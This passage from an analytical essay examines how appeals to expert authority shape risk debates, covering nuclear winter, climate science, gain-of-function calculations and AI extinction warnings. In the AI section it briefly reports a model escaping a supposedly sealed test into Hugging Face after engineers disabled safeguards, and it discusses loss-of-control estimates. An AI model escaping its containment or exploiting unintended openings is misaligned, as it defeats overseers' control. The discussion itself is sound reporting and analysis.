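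These models calculate what happens once smoke is high in the atmosphere, but how much gets there is a separate problem. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's group replied that the team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn. Researchers had already flown aircraft through the smoke of a large fire in the 1980s to measure how much sunlight it blocked, according to Science Musings (1986).

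In 2021 Congress asked the National Academies for an independent review, which they published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It follows the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and finds serious uncertainty at every step. The uncertainty is especially large for fires, because nobody has good data on how much fuel a modern city contains or how its rubble burns. The committee thought earlier studies had often assumed too big a war. Some had both sides firing their whole arsenals, but the committee thought about half was more likely.

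The committee did no modelling and did not connect any size of war to any amount of cooling, so neither side can cite it for an estimate of cooling. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. That advice is sensible for estimating what is likely, but someone deciding whether to risk a nuclear war also needs to know about the extreme cases.

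The longest-lasting damage may have been to research. A 2024 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which defensehub summarises in *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, criticises American security officials for neglecting nuclear winter and says that government interest and research funding fell. Sagan's critics may have made the subject embarrassing, but funding would have fallen anyway when the Cold War ended.

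### Two NASAs

James Hansen ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a climate laboratory in New York. On June 23, 1988, during a heat wave, he told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was really getting warmer. He based this on global temperatures, which were about 0.4 °C above their 1951–80 average. That was three times their usual variation of about 0.13 °C, and chance would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time.

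The calculation shows that the warming was unlikely to be chance, but not what caused it. Hansen blamed greenhouse gases because the warming resembled what his models predicted, and he gave no percentage for that conclusion. *The New York Times* reported that he was 99% certain that carbon dioxide and other gases were the cause. Many of his colleagues thought that even his actual statements went too far, and a year later *Science* ran an article headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat".

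James Hansen's reputation recovered because scientists could keep checking his claim against measured temperatures. The world continued to warm, though more slowly than in the middle of his three scenarios, partly because countries phased out some of the gases he had included. Sagan's claim about nuclear war could not be tested this way without a nuclear war.

NASA was sometimes reluctant to lend Hansen its name. In 1989 White House officials changed his written testimony to Congress to make his conclusions sound less certain. In 2006 he complained that the agency's press staff were trying to control what he said in public, and NASA's inspector general later found that the press office had played down climate research.

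In March 2012, 49 former NASA employees, seven of them Apollo astronauts, wrote to the agency's head. They asked NASA and Hansen's institute to stop making "unproven remarks" about carbon dioxide and catastrophic climate change. They said they feared damage to the reputation of NASA and of science. NASA's chief scientist answered that the agency did not tell its researchers what to conclude, and invited the signers to make their case in scientific journals.

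The signers had less basis than Hansen for borrowing NASA's name, because most were astronauts, engineers and managers, whereas Hansen's job was to study the climate. But the Moon landings were no reason to believe Hansen either. His claim was strong because it rested on his institute's temperature records and models, which other researchers could check.

Two decades of climate warnings do not appear to have damaged NASA as the signers feared. In a 2019 Pew Research Center poll, about four in five Americans viewed the agency favourably, with little difference between the parties. But NASA is also known for launching rockets and photographing galaxies, so it can probably survive an argument that would hurt a body known only for its climate research.

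### The George C. Marshall Institute

Sceptics had borrowed this kind of prestige long before 2012. The physicists Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984. Jastrow had set up the Goddard Institute that Hansen later ran. Seitz, a cousin of the Russell Seitz who attacked nuclear winter, had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Nierenberg had worked on the Manhattan Project and directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, a major centre of climate research. They first argued for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, which many other physicists thought could not work.

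In 1989 the three turned to global warming. They argued that the sun explained much of the warming so far, noting that a good part of it had come before 1940, when people had emitted much less carbon dioxide. They expected the sun to weaken in the next century and offset some of the greenhouse effect. Officials in George H. W. Bush's White House took their report seriously.

Nierenberg's credentials were more relevant to the subject than those of most of the astronauts in 2012, and the argument about 1940 was worth answering. The prediction has since proved wrong. The sun's output has stayed flat or declined slightly, and the world is more than half a degree warmer than in 1989.

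In 1998, Seitz wrote a letter inviting American scientists to sign a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set limits on greenhouse gases. He signed it as a past president of the National Academy of Sciences. The letter came with an article, partly by researchers linked to the Marshall Institute, that closely imitated the format of the academy's journal. The academy's council announced that the journal had not published the article and that the petition did not reflect the academy's own reports. An institution can publicly distance itself in this way when somebody uses its name without permission, but this is much harder when most of its members are the ones using the name.

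The National Academy of Sciences never studied Reagan's missile defence plan. In 2006 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. asked Frank Press, the academy's president through most of the 1980s, why it hadn't. Pielke writes in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that Press told him roughly 60% of the members had signed a petition against the plan. Press thought politicians would therefore dismiss any report, even one by a balanced committee.

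Pielke concludes that the petition hurt everyone, because the country never got an independent assessment. He overstates the loss, since the American Physical Society published a long and influential study of the plan's laser and particle-beam weapons in 1987. Press was also recalling his reasons two decades later. But if Press remembered correctly, the academy lost its usefulness on the question even though no one had shown it was wrong about anything.

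Both sides of the climate argument still want official backing. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose a group of climate sceptics to write a report, while the Environmental Protection Agency was proposing to drop its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Waldman and Harvey (2025) report in *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* that the National Academies answered with their own report in September.

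### A false date for the glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, made an embarrassing mistake in its 2007 report. In the second volume, on the effects of climate change, it said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued. Many of them are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast.

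The date came from a remark by an Indian glaciologist that *New Scientist* reported in 1999. The environmental group WWF repeated it in 2005, and the IPCC cited WWF. An older study had given the year as 2350, which may have added to the confusion. A careful reader could have caught the error without knowing glaciology, because the passage described the glaciers shrinking from 500,000 square kilometres to 100,000, but the same section gave their total area as about 30,000.

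When a study for the Indian government questioned the claim in November 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, made things worse by dismissing the study as "voodoo science". In January 2010 newspapers traced the date to its source, and the IPCC expressed regret.

The panel's prestige rested mainly on the first volume of its reports, which covers the physics of the climate. Ice specialists wrote that volume's chapter on glaciers, and it did not contain the date. Readers trusted a regional claim in the second volume because the same three-thousand-page report also contained much better work.

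In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August that the process had worked well overall but needed reform. It found that the second volume had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. It recommended that editors ensure authors answer reviewers' objections, and that the IPCC check sources outside scientific journals more strictly and adopt a policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC adopted many of these changes over the next two years.

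Public belief in climate change fell before the glacier error became news, although the error is often blamed for the fall. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of Americans who thought the world was warming fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% at the turn of 2010. The second survey ended two weeks before the glacier story broke. By June 2010, after months of bad publicity, the share had risen to 61%. The recession and a leak of climate scientists' emails in November 2009 may have contributed to the fall.

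The outside review may not have repaired much trust, since few members of the public have probably read it. It was useful because it made a similar mistake less likely. The corrected warning is still serious, as more recent studies project that the region's glaciers will lose at least a third of their ice by 2100.

### When scientists take a position

Too much else was going on in cases like these to isolate the effect of the borrowing, so researchers have created fictional scientists and varied what they say.

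John Kotcher and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2017. They showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. Each person saw one of six posts, which ranged in advocacy from reporting a finding to demanding a particular policy. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly. With about 200 people for each post, the experiment could easily have missed other small losses.

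The same research group then tested Wilson's credibility on more topics. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) asked 2,453 Americans to read a newspaper article in which he described a danger. In some versions he only gave information, and in others he also proposed either a mild law that would warn the public or a more controversial one that would regulate or compel. The table shows how each proposal changed his credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with giving information alone.

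| Subject | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Wilson lost credibility only when he wanted to require every American to get a flu shot each year, and the loss was moderate, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Controversy alone doesn't explain it, because participants considered the stronger climate proposal almost as controversial and it didn't reduce his credibility. People may object more to a law about their own bodies, but Beall and colleagues tested only one such law.

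Newer experiments have gone beyond articles and posts. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) had 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or joined it. At least among readers of a short description, neither action reduced the credibility of the scientist or of environmental scientists in general, changed views on oil and gas drilling, or won the protesters more support.

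In a Dutch experiment, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 people one of two versions of an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the professor more credible when he urged them to get rid of their tiles, mainly because they thought he cared more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to act. The advocating version was also about a quarter longer, and in it the professor admitted uncertainty and described his own garden, either of which could have made him more likeable. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, so the result may not hold for more divisive topics.

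Warning of harm may even help a scientist's credibility. In an online experiment that repeated earlier work, Hicks and Lobato found no clear loss of trust when a scientist disclosed personal values. But participants seemed to trust a scientist who found that a chemical was harmful more than one who found it safe. If that holds more widely, people who reassure the public start at a disadvantage unrelated to their evidence.

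### When a journal picks a candidate

The clearest losses come from party politics. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang told half of a sample of Americans about the endorsement and the rest about the journal's new page design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). He analysed the answers of 3,885 people who supported Biden or Donald Trump.

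Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement cut trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. These effects are very large compared with that of the 97% message about climate scientists, which moved people's own beliefs by 0.1 or less. The distrust also changed what people did. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 23% of those who knew about the endorsement.

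Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by about 0.15 standard deviations, a smaller drop than in their trust in *Nature*. Their belief in human-caused climate change did not measurably change. Biden supporters trusted *Nature* only slightly more, and the endorsement did not noticeably improve anyone's opinion of Biden.

Some of this loss is reasonable, because a journal that takes sides in an election gives readers information about its possible biases. The effect was largest among Trump supporters who had not expected an endorsement, which suggests they were responding to new information. The fall in trust in the journal's knowledge is harder to defend, since an editorial about Trump doesn't make the journal's papers on vaccines any worse.

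Papadopolous, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reran Zhang's analysis on his data and got the same results apart from trivial differences. That rules out mistakes in the calculations but not an unusual sample. Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem better in *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*, running three experiments with 6,281 people and using the endorsements of several journals in 2020 and 2024. Participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with extracts from its endorsement. Those who read the extracts trusted science less. According to Pielke, trust fell among moderates as well as conservatives but hardly changed among liberals.

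A referee made a fair objection to Zhang's study in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The experiment shows that an endorsement can do harm when people hear about it, but it doesn't show how much harm this one did in 2020, when many Americans never heard of it. Zhang accepts the objection. He also measured trust only once, within minutes, so the effect may have faded by the following week.

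The experiments on policy and those on elections differ in two ways. Wilson was one person recommending a measure, whereas *Nature* was an institution choosing between parties. The results therefore don't show whether an institution would lose as much credibility by backing a carbon tax, or whether *Nature* could have criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic without losing credibility if it had not told people how to vote. Zhang suggests testing the second possibility.

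What people say they want from scientists is a poor guide to how they will react when a scientist takes a side. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, most respondents in most countries wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking. Someone can sincerely want that and still resent a scientist who backs a policy they oppose.

*Nature*'s editors discussed Zhang's results in 2023 and decided that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it. In 2024 they endorsed Kamala Harris. An institution may reasonably accept a loss of trust to say something important, and the editors thought silence would be worse. Hyde, in *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, argues that such exceptions should be rare. The editors had evidence that an endorsement would persuade hardly anyone, and that some of the readers it drove away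 would not see the journal's advice on vaccines either.

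## Whether appeals to authority crowd out debate about the risk

*Nature*'s endorsements reduced some readers' trust in the journal. Appeals to authority may also harm debate if people argue about who is speaking instead of about the danger. Critics make three complaints of this kind: that a speaker's credentials replace argument about the risk estimate, that talk of a distant catastrophe takes attention from harms already happening, and that technical disputes between experts leave no room for argument about values. Any of these could be true while the other two are false, so each needs its own evidence.

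### Who asked where the 10% came from

Six days after Coxon's posts, the science writer Philip Ball complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his estimate. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he describes a CNN interviewer asking Coxon how AI could wipe people out. Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test and into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything more to offer, because telling that story required no inside knowledge. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were saying this.

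In October, Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that most coverage assumed the people making the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists help decide who counts as an expert when they choose whom to interview and what to ask.

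Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that the media too rarely separate what Coxon could report first-hand from claims that were speculative or outside his expertise.

These are impressions from people who follow the news closely, and nobody seems to have counted how many reports asked Hubinger for his reasoning. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, also found that the coverage gave few answers. But some journalists looked into the warnings. The American radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, to the history of the idea, and VandeHei and Allen told their readers that nobody could validate the insiders' claims.

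Ball's own articles show how hard it is to avoid discussing the speaker. He calls Coxon a junior researcher, and in October he wrote that the real counter-argument was "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". An objection to the framing gives Hubinger no more reason to explain his number than the television interviews did. Ball's best point is factual and comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. OpenAI's engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This makes the incident look more like carelessness than rebellion, though Coxon also worries about models exploiting openings that nobody meant to leave.

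An interviewer could have asked Hubinger to break his estimate into steps. Suppose somebody estimates an 80% chance that a company builds superhuman AI within ten years, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 35% chance that it then kills everyone. Multiplying these gives about 11%. A critic who accepts the first two numbers but puts the last at 1% gets about 0.3%. The numbers would still be guesses, but the two would know they disagree about what an uncontrolled AI would do, and could argue about that.

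### Once in 1,000 years or once in 33 billion

Biologists had this kind of argument about gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that help viruses spread between mammals. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS while the government reviewed the risks and benefits, according to Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016).

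Two months later Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of a health security centre in Baltimore, published an estimate of the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started from American accident reports. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous pathogens operated for 2,044 laboratory-years, and four people caught infections in high-containment laboratories, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of how influenza spreads gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work.

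To estimate the death toll, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's people, as past ones had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They concluded that each laboratory-year would cause 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths on average.

They also wrote that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because 1% of 24% of 7 billion people is about 17 million, and only a number of that size gives an average of 2,000. Rozell (2015) reviewed the dispute in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, and the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a summary by him that repeats the 2 million figure. Publishing a calculation lets others check it, but they don't always do so.

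Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who ran such experiments, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same accident reports and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people far less often than once in 33 billion years.

He pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus. The reports covered about 70,000 person-years, so he put the chance of a viral infection below 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He divided this by 10 for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, by about 3 for vaccination, and by 5 for antiviral drugs. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected an infection less than once in a million years. He also reduced his opponents' estimate of the chance that an infection would spread, dividing it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker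 would give off less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Under 1 in 1 million |
| The infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Both happen, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 33 billion |

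Compared like for like, the two results differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

### Why the calculations differed

Lipsitch and Inglesby, replying to Fouchier, objected to how he had handled the lack of viral infections. By the same 3/*N* rule that applies to the years without nuclear war, 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection are compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, close to the 0.2% he was trying to replace. Many of those years came from laboratories that worked on bacteria or at other safety levels, so the upper limit for high-containment virus laboratories should be higher still.

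Counting by person had a similar problem, because some people with permission to enter a laboratory may rarely go in. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had instead recorded the hours its staff worked in high-containment laboratories. Three infections occurred in 634,500 hours, which is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. That is roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting figure.

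Most of the gap came from Fouchier's safety factors. He acknowledged that nobody knew how much his laboratory's precautions helped and assumed a factor of at least 10. Lipsitch and Inglesby called that factor arbitrary and also objected to his two factors of 100. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and prompt treatment would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. They added that Fouchier was counting some of the protection twice, because many workers in the accident records had already had vaccines and drugs.

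Fouchier also multiplied the safeguards as though they would fail independently, but treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the infection. Rozell cites a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. If 5% of infections go unnoticed and spread as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby feared, Fouchier's two factors of 100 together cut the risk about 20-fold, not 10,000-fold. A high-containment laboratory's precautions also do little to protect workers in the next laboratory if staff send out dangerous material because they wrongly think it is safe, as happened in three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

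Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may overstate the risk in an unusually careful one. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should take his precautions into account. Their original article listed several reasons why their estimate might be too high, as well as reasons why it might be too low, such as weaker safety rules in other countries.

The debate sometimes turned to the participants themselves. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent, and Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no stake in the outcome to direct the official assessment. They also reminded readers that he had once called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". This was fair, because he now argued that such viruses would probably spread poorly among people.

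The government commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment implied a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in any American laboratory doing this research would cause a pandemic. If there were ten such laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would give a chance of 0.1% to 1% a year, and Fouchier's would give less than one in 3 billion. Gryphon's range is mostly below the first estimate but far above the second.

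Credentials did not crowd out debate in this case. Professors on both sides published their calculations in the same journal, and readers needed only basic arithmetic to find the step where they differed. The two sides did not reach agreement, and the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. These calculations were possible only because laboratories had reported their accidents, and people who estimate the chance of an AI takeover have no such record.

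### Where people who disagree about AI part ways

People who disagree about AI do give reasons when they have time. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted 2025) used AI models to analyse conversations about AI's risks on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews often last hours. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and labelled each premise as a claim about current facts, the future, causes, definitions or values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

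The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests. In 82% of more than 9,000 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For those pairs, the researchers used the models to look for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the guests settled all the others.

| Kind of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
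|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Most of the remaining disagreements were about definitions. In one pair, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

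This counts against the idea that experts on AI risk have nothing to offer but their standing. It bears much less on Ball's complaint, because a three-hour podcast leaves room for explanations that don't fit into four minutes on CNN. The guests are also a narrow sample, drawn from one podcast whose audience likes technical argument. The researchers note that they studied the reasoning the guests expressed, which may differ from the reasoning that convinced them.

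### The distraction argument

Many critics of extinction warnings are concerned less with the estimate of the risk than with the problems the warnings draw attention away from. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Ball lists fraud, sexual images of children and faked political videos among the dangers that need laws now. He cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, for the view that existential claims can obscure these dangers, whether or not anyone intends them to.

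Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. He compares AI executives with the heads of American cigarette companies, who met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, do something new by filling the debate with talk of future dangers, so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control what they have made. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

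Kayser-Bril's main political example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, she repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and moments later she praised voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. He writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

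The speech shows how far endorsements can spread a statement, since a sentence from a small non-profit in San Francisco reached the head of the EU's executive in under four months. But it is poor evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. In the same speech, von der Leyen urged legislators to finish the AI Act quickly, and they agreed on it that December. The Act covers many present harms, with rules for AI used in hiring, credit and policing and a requirement to label deepfakes. The Commission did propose delaying and loosening parts of it in November 2025, but that was more than two years after the speech, and its stated reasons were simpler rules and competitiveness.

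Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, also cite the speech as a sign that the idea is shaping policy. Their other examples are Yoshua Bengio's appointment to help write the EU's code of practice for AI models and the 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm. These examples show that people who worry about extinction gained influence, but they would be evidence of distraction only if people working on present harms had lost influence.

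*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step and finds its causal links unproven. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could also explain the growing fear. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has an interest in the result. The paper's reasoning holds regardless, though the links it found unproven may still exist.

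### What 10,800 people said after reading the headlines

The best test of the distraction argument measures public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how much it would matter.

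The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms. Whatever they had read, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

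One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction that could easily be chance.

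The main questions let people rate every danger highly, so they didn't have to choose which to be concerned about. Participants also answered after reading a few headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully than the paper's title does. She told the University of Zurich, for *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems.

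The experiments also can't show what happens to newspaper space, research money or laws. Even with good data, the answer could depend on whether one counts totals or shares. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about AI, 60 of them about present harms. After a famous resignation it runs 150, 70 of them about present harms. Those harms now get more stories, but their share has fallen from 60% to 47%. The smaller share takes nothing away from readers, but in a government office that can draft only one bill a year, it may mean no bill on present harms.

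The evidence from 2023, the year of the extinction statement, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as more extreme dangers. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned AI's present effects. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit the same week, three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control, and only one was about harm to society. Crowding out is especially plausible at a summit because the number of sessions is fixed.

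### When more research prolongs the argument

Even an open debate about probabilities can leave out the values behind a dispute. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that opponents often disagree about values but argue about facts, because facts sound more respectable. More research then gives both sides more evidence to cite, because nature is complicated enough for competent scientists to find support for very different positions. Sarewitz called this an "excess of objectivity".

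One of his examples is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Scientists spent years studying how fast water moves through the rock. In the 1990s they found traces of chlorine from atomic bomb tests deep inside the mountain, which suggested that some water had come down within about fifty years. The research had made the experts less certain. Many Nevadans also objected to taking other states' waste at all, and measuring the water could not settle whether that was fair.

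Different sciences can also suit different values. In 2001 two researchers reported finding genes from engineered maize in native Mexican varieties. Plant geneticists tended to attack the methods, while ecologists were more likely to see the finding as a warning. Sarewitz thought each field's way of looking at nature made some outcomes seem more important than others, so asking "the scientists" could not settle the matter. He proposed arguing about the values openly and making a political decision, then using science to pursue the goal and check progress.

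His account fits part of the gain-of-function dispute. Nobody asked the billions of people whom a laboratory pandemic might infect whether they accepted the risk, and neither calculation could determine whether they should have had a say. Critics of Asilomar had made a similar complaint. But the numbers still mattered a great deal, because if Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years was right, hardly anyone would have had a reason to object, whatever their values. If the chance was nearer one in 1,000 each year, people had to decide how much risk the knowledge was worth.

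The cigarette companies' calls for more research prolonged the argument over smoking, as Sarewitz would predict. But the case also shows a problem with his remedy, because smokers could not weigh the pleasure of a cigarette against the danger until researchers had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Somebody who wants to delay a decision can also say that a dispute is really about values, even when the evidence is already good.

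Koçak and colleagues' results suggest that the argument over AI extinction is less about values than Sarewitz might expect, since almost everyone opposes extinction. Values matter more when people discuss what to give up to avoid it. The 2.5% threshold for a $20 trillion halt to AI development assumed a government willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death. If it would spend only $1 million, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 25% to justify the halt. This tenfold change is larger than the difference between the forecasting panel's 2% and its 10%, and AI researchers have no special authority to decide how much a government should spend to prevent a death.

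### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., who criticised the scientists' petition against missile defence, compares experts to people helping a visitor find dinner. An advocate recommends one restaurant, while an honest broker hands over a guide to all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose. Pielke considers open advocacy a normal part of democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts claim that the science requires the policy they prefer.

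He also distinguishes two kinds of political situation. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast nearly settles what to do. In an argument about abortion, people want different things, and no scientific finding will make them agree. An expert who treats the second situation like the first will present a moral choice as a technical one.

AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. As in the tornado example, people agree that they want to survive, but they disagree about whether a catastrophe is coming and how much they would lose by taking shelter. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a larger risk from AI in return for a faster cure, whereas a healthy parent of small children might not. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is information that both of them can use. The 2023 statement is open advocacy about what the world's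 priorities should be.

An expert who believes that one option would kill everyone can hardly be expected to follow Pielke's ideal and list that option neutrally beside the others. The most practical argument for neutrality, that advocacy destroys a scientist's credibility, has turned out to be weak, since the fictional Dave Wilson usually lost no credibility by recommending a policy.

Choosing which options to list also depends on values. A guide to AI policy could include a worldwide halt, public ownership of the largest models or no new rules at all, and leaving out any of these would help its opponents. Pielke argues that a committee with varied views will usually do better than one person. But most readers could not tell which options the committee had dropped, so they would have to trust the list because of who was on the committee.
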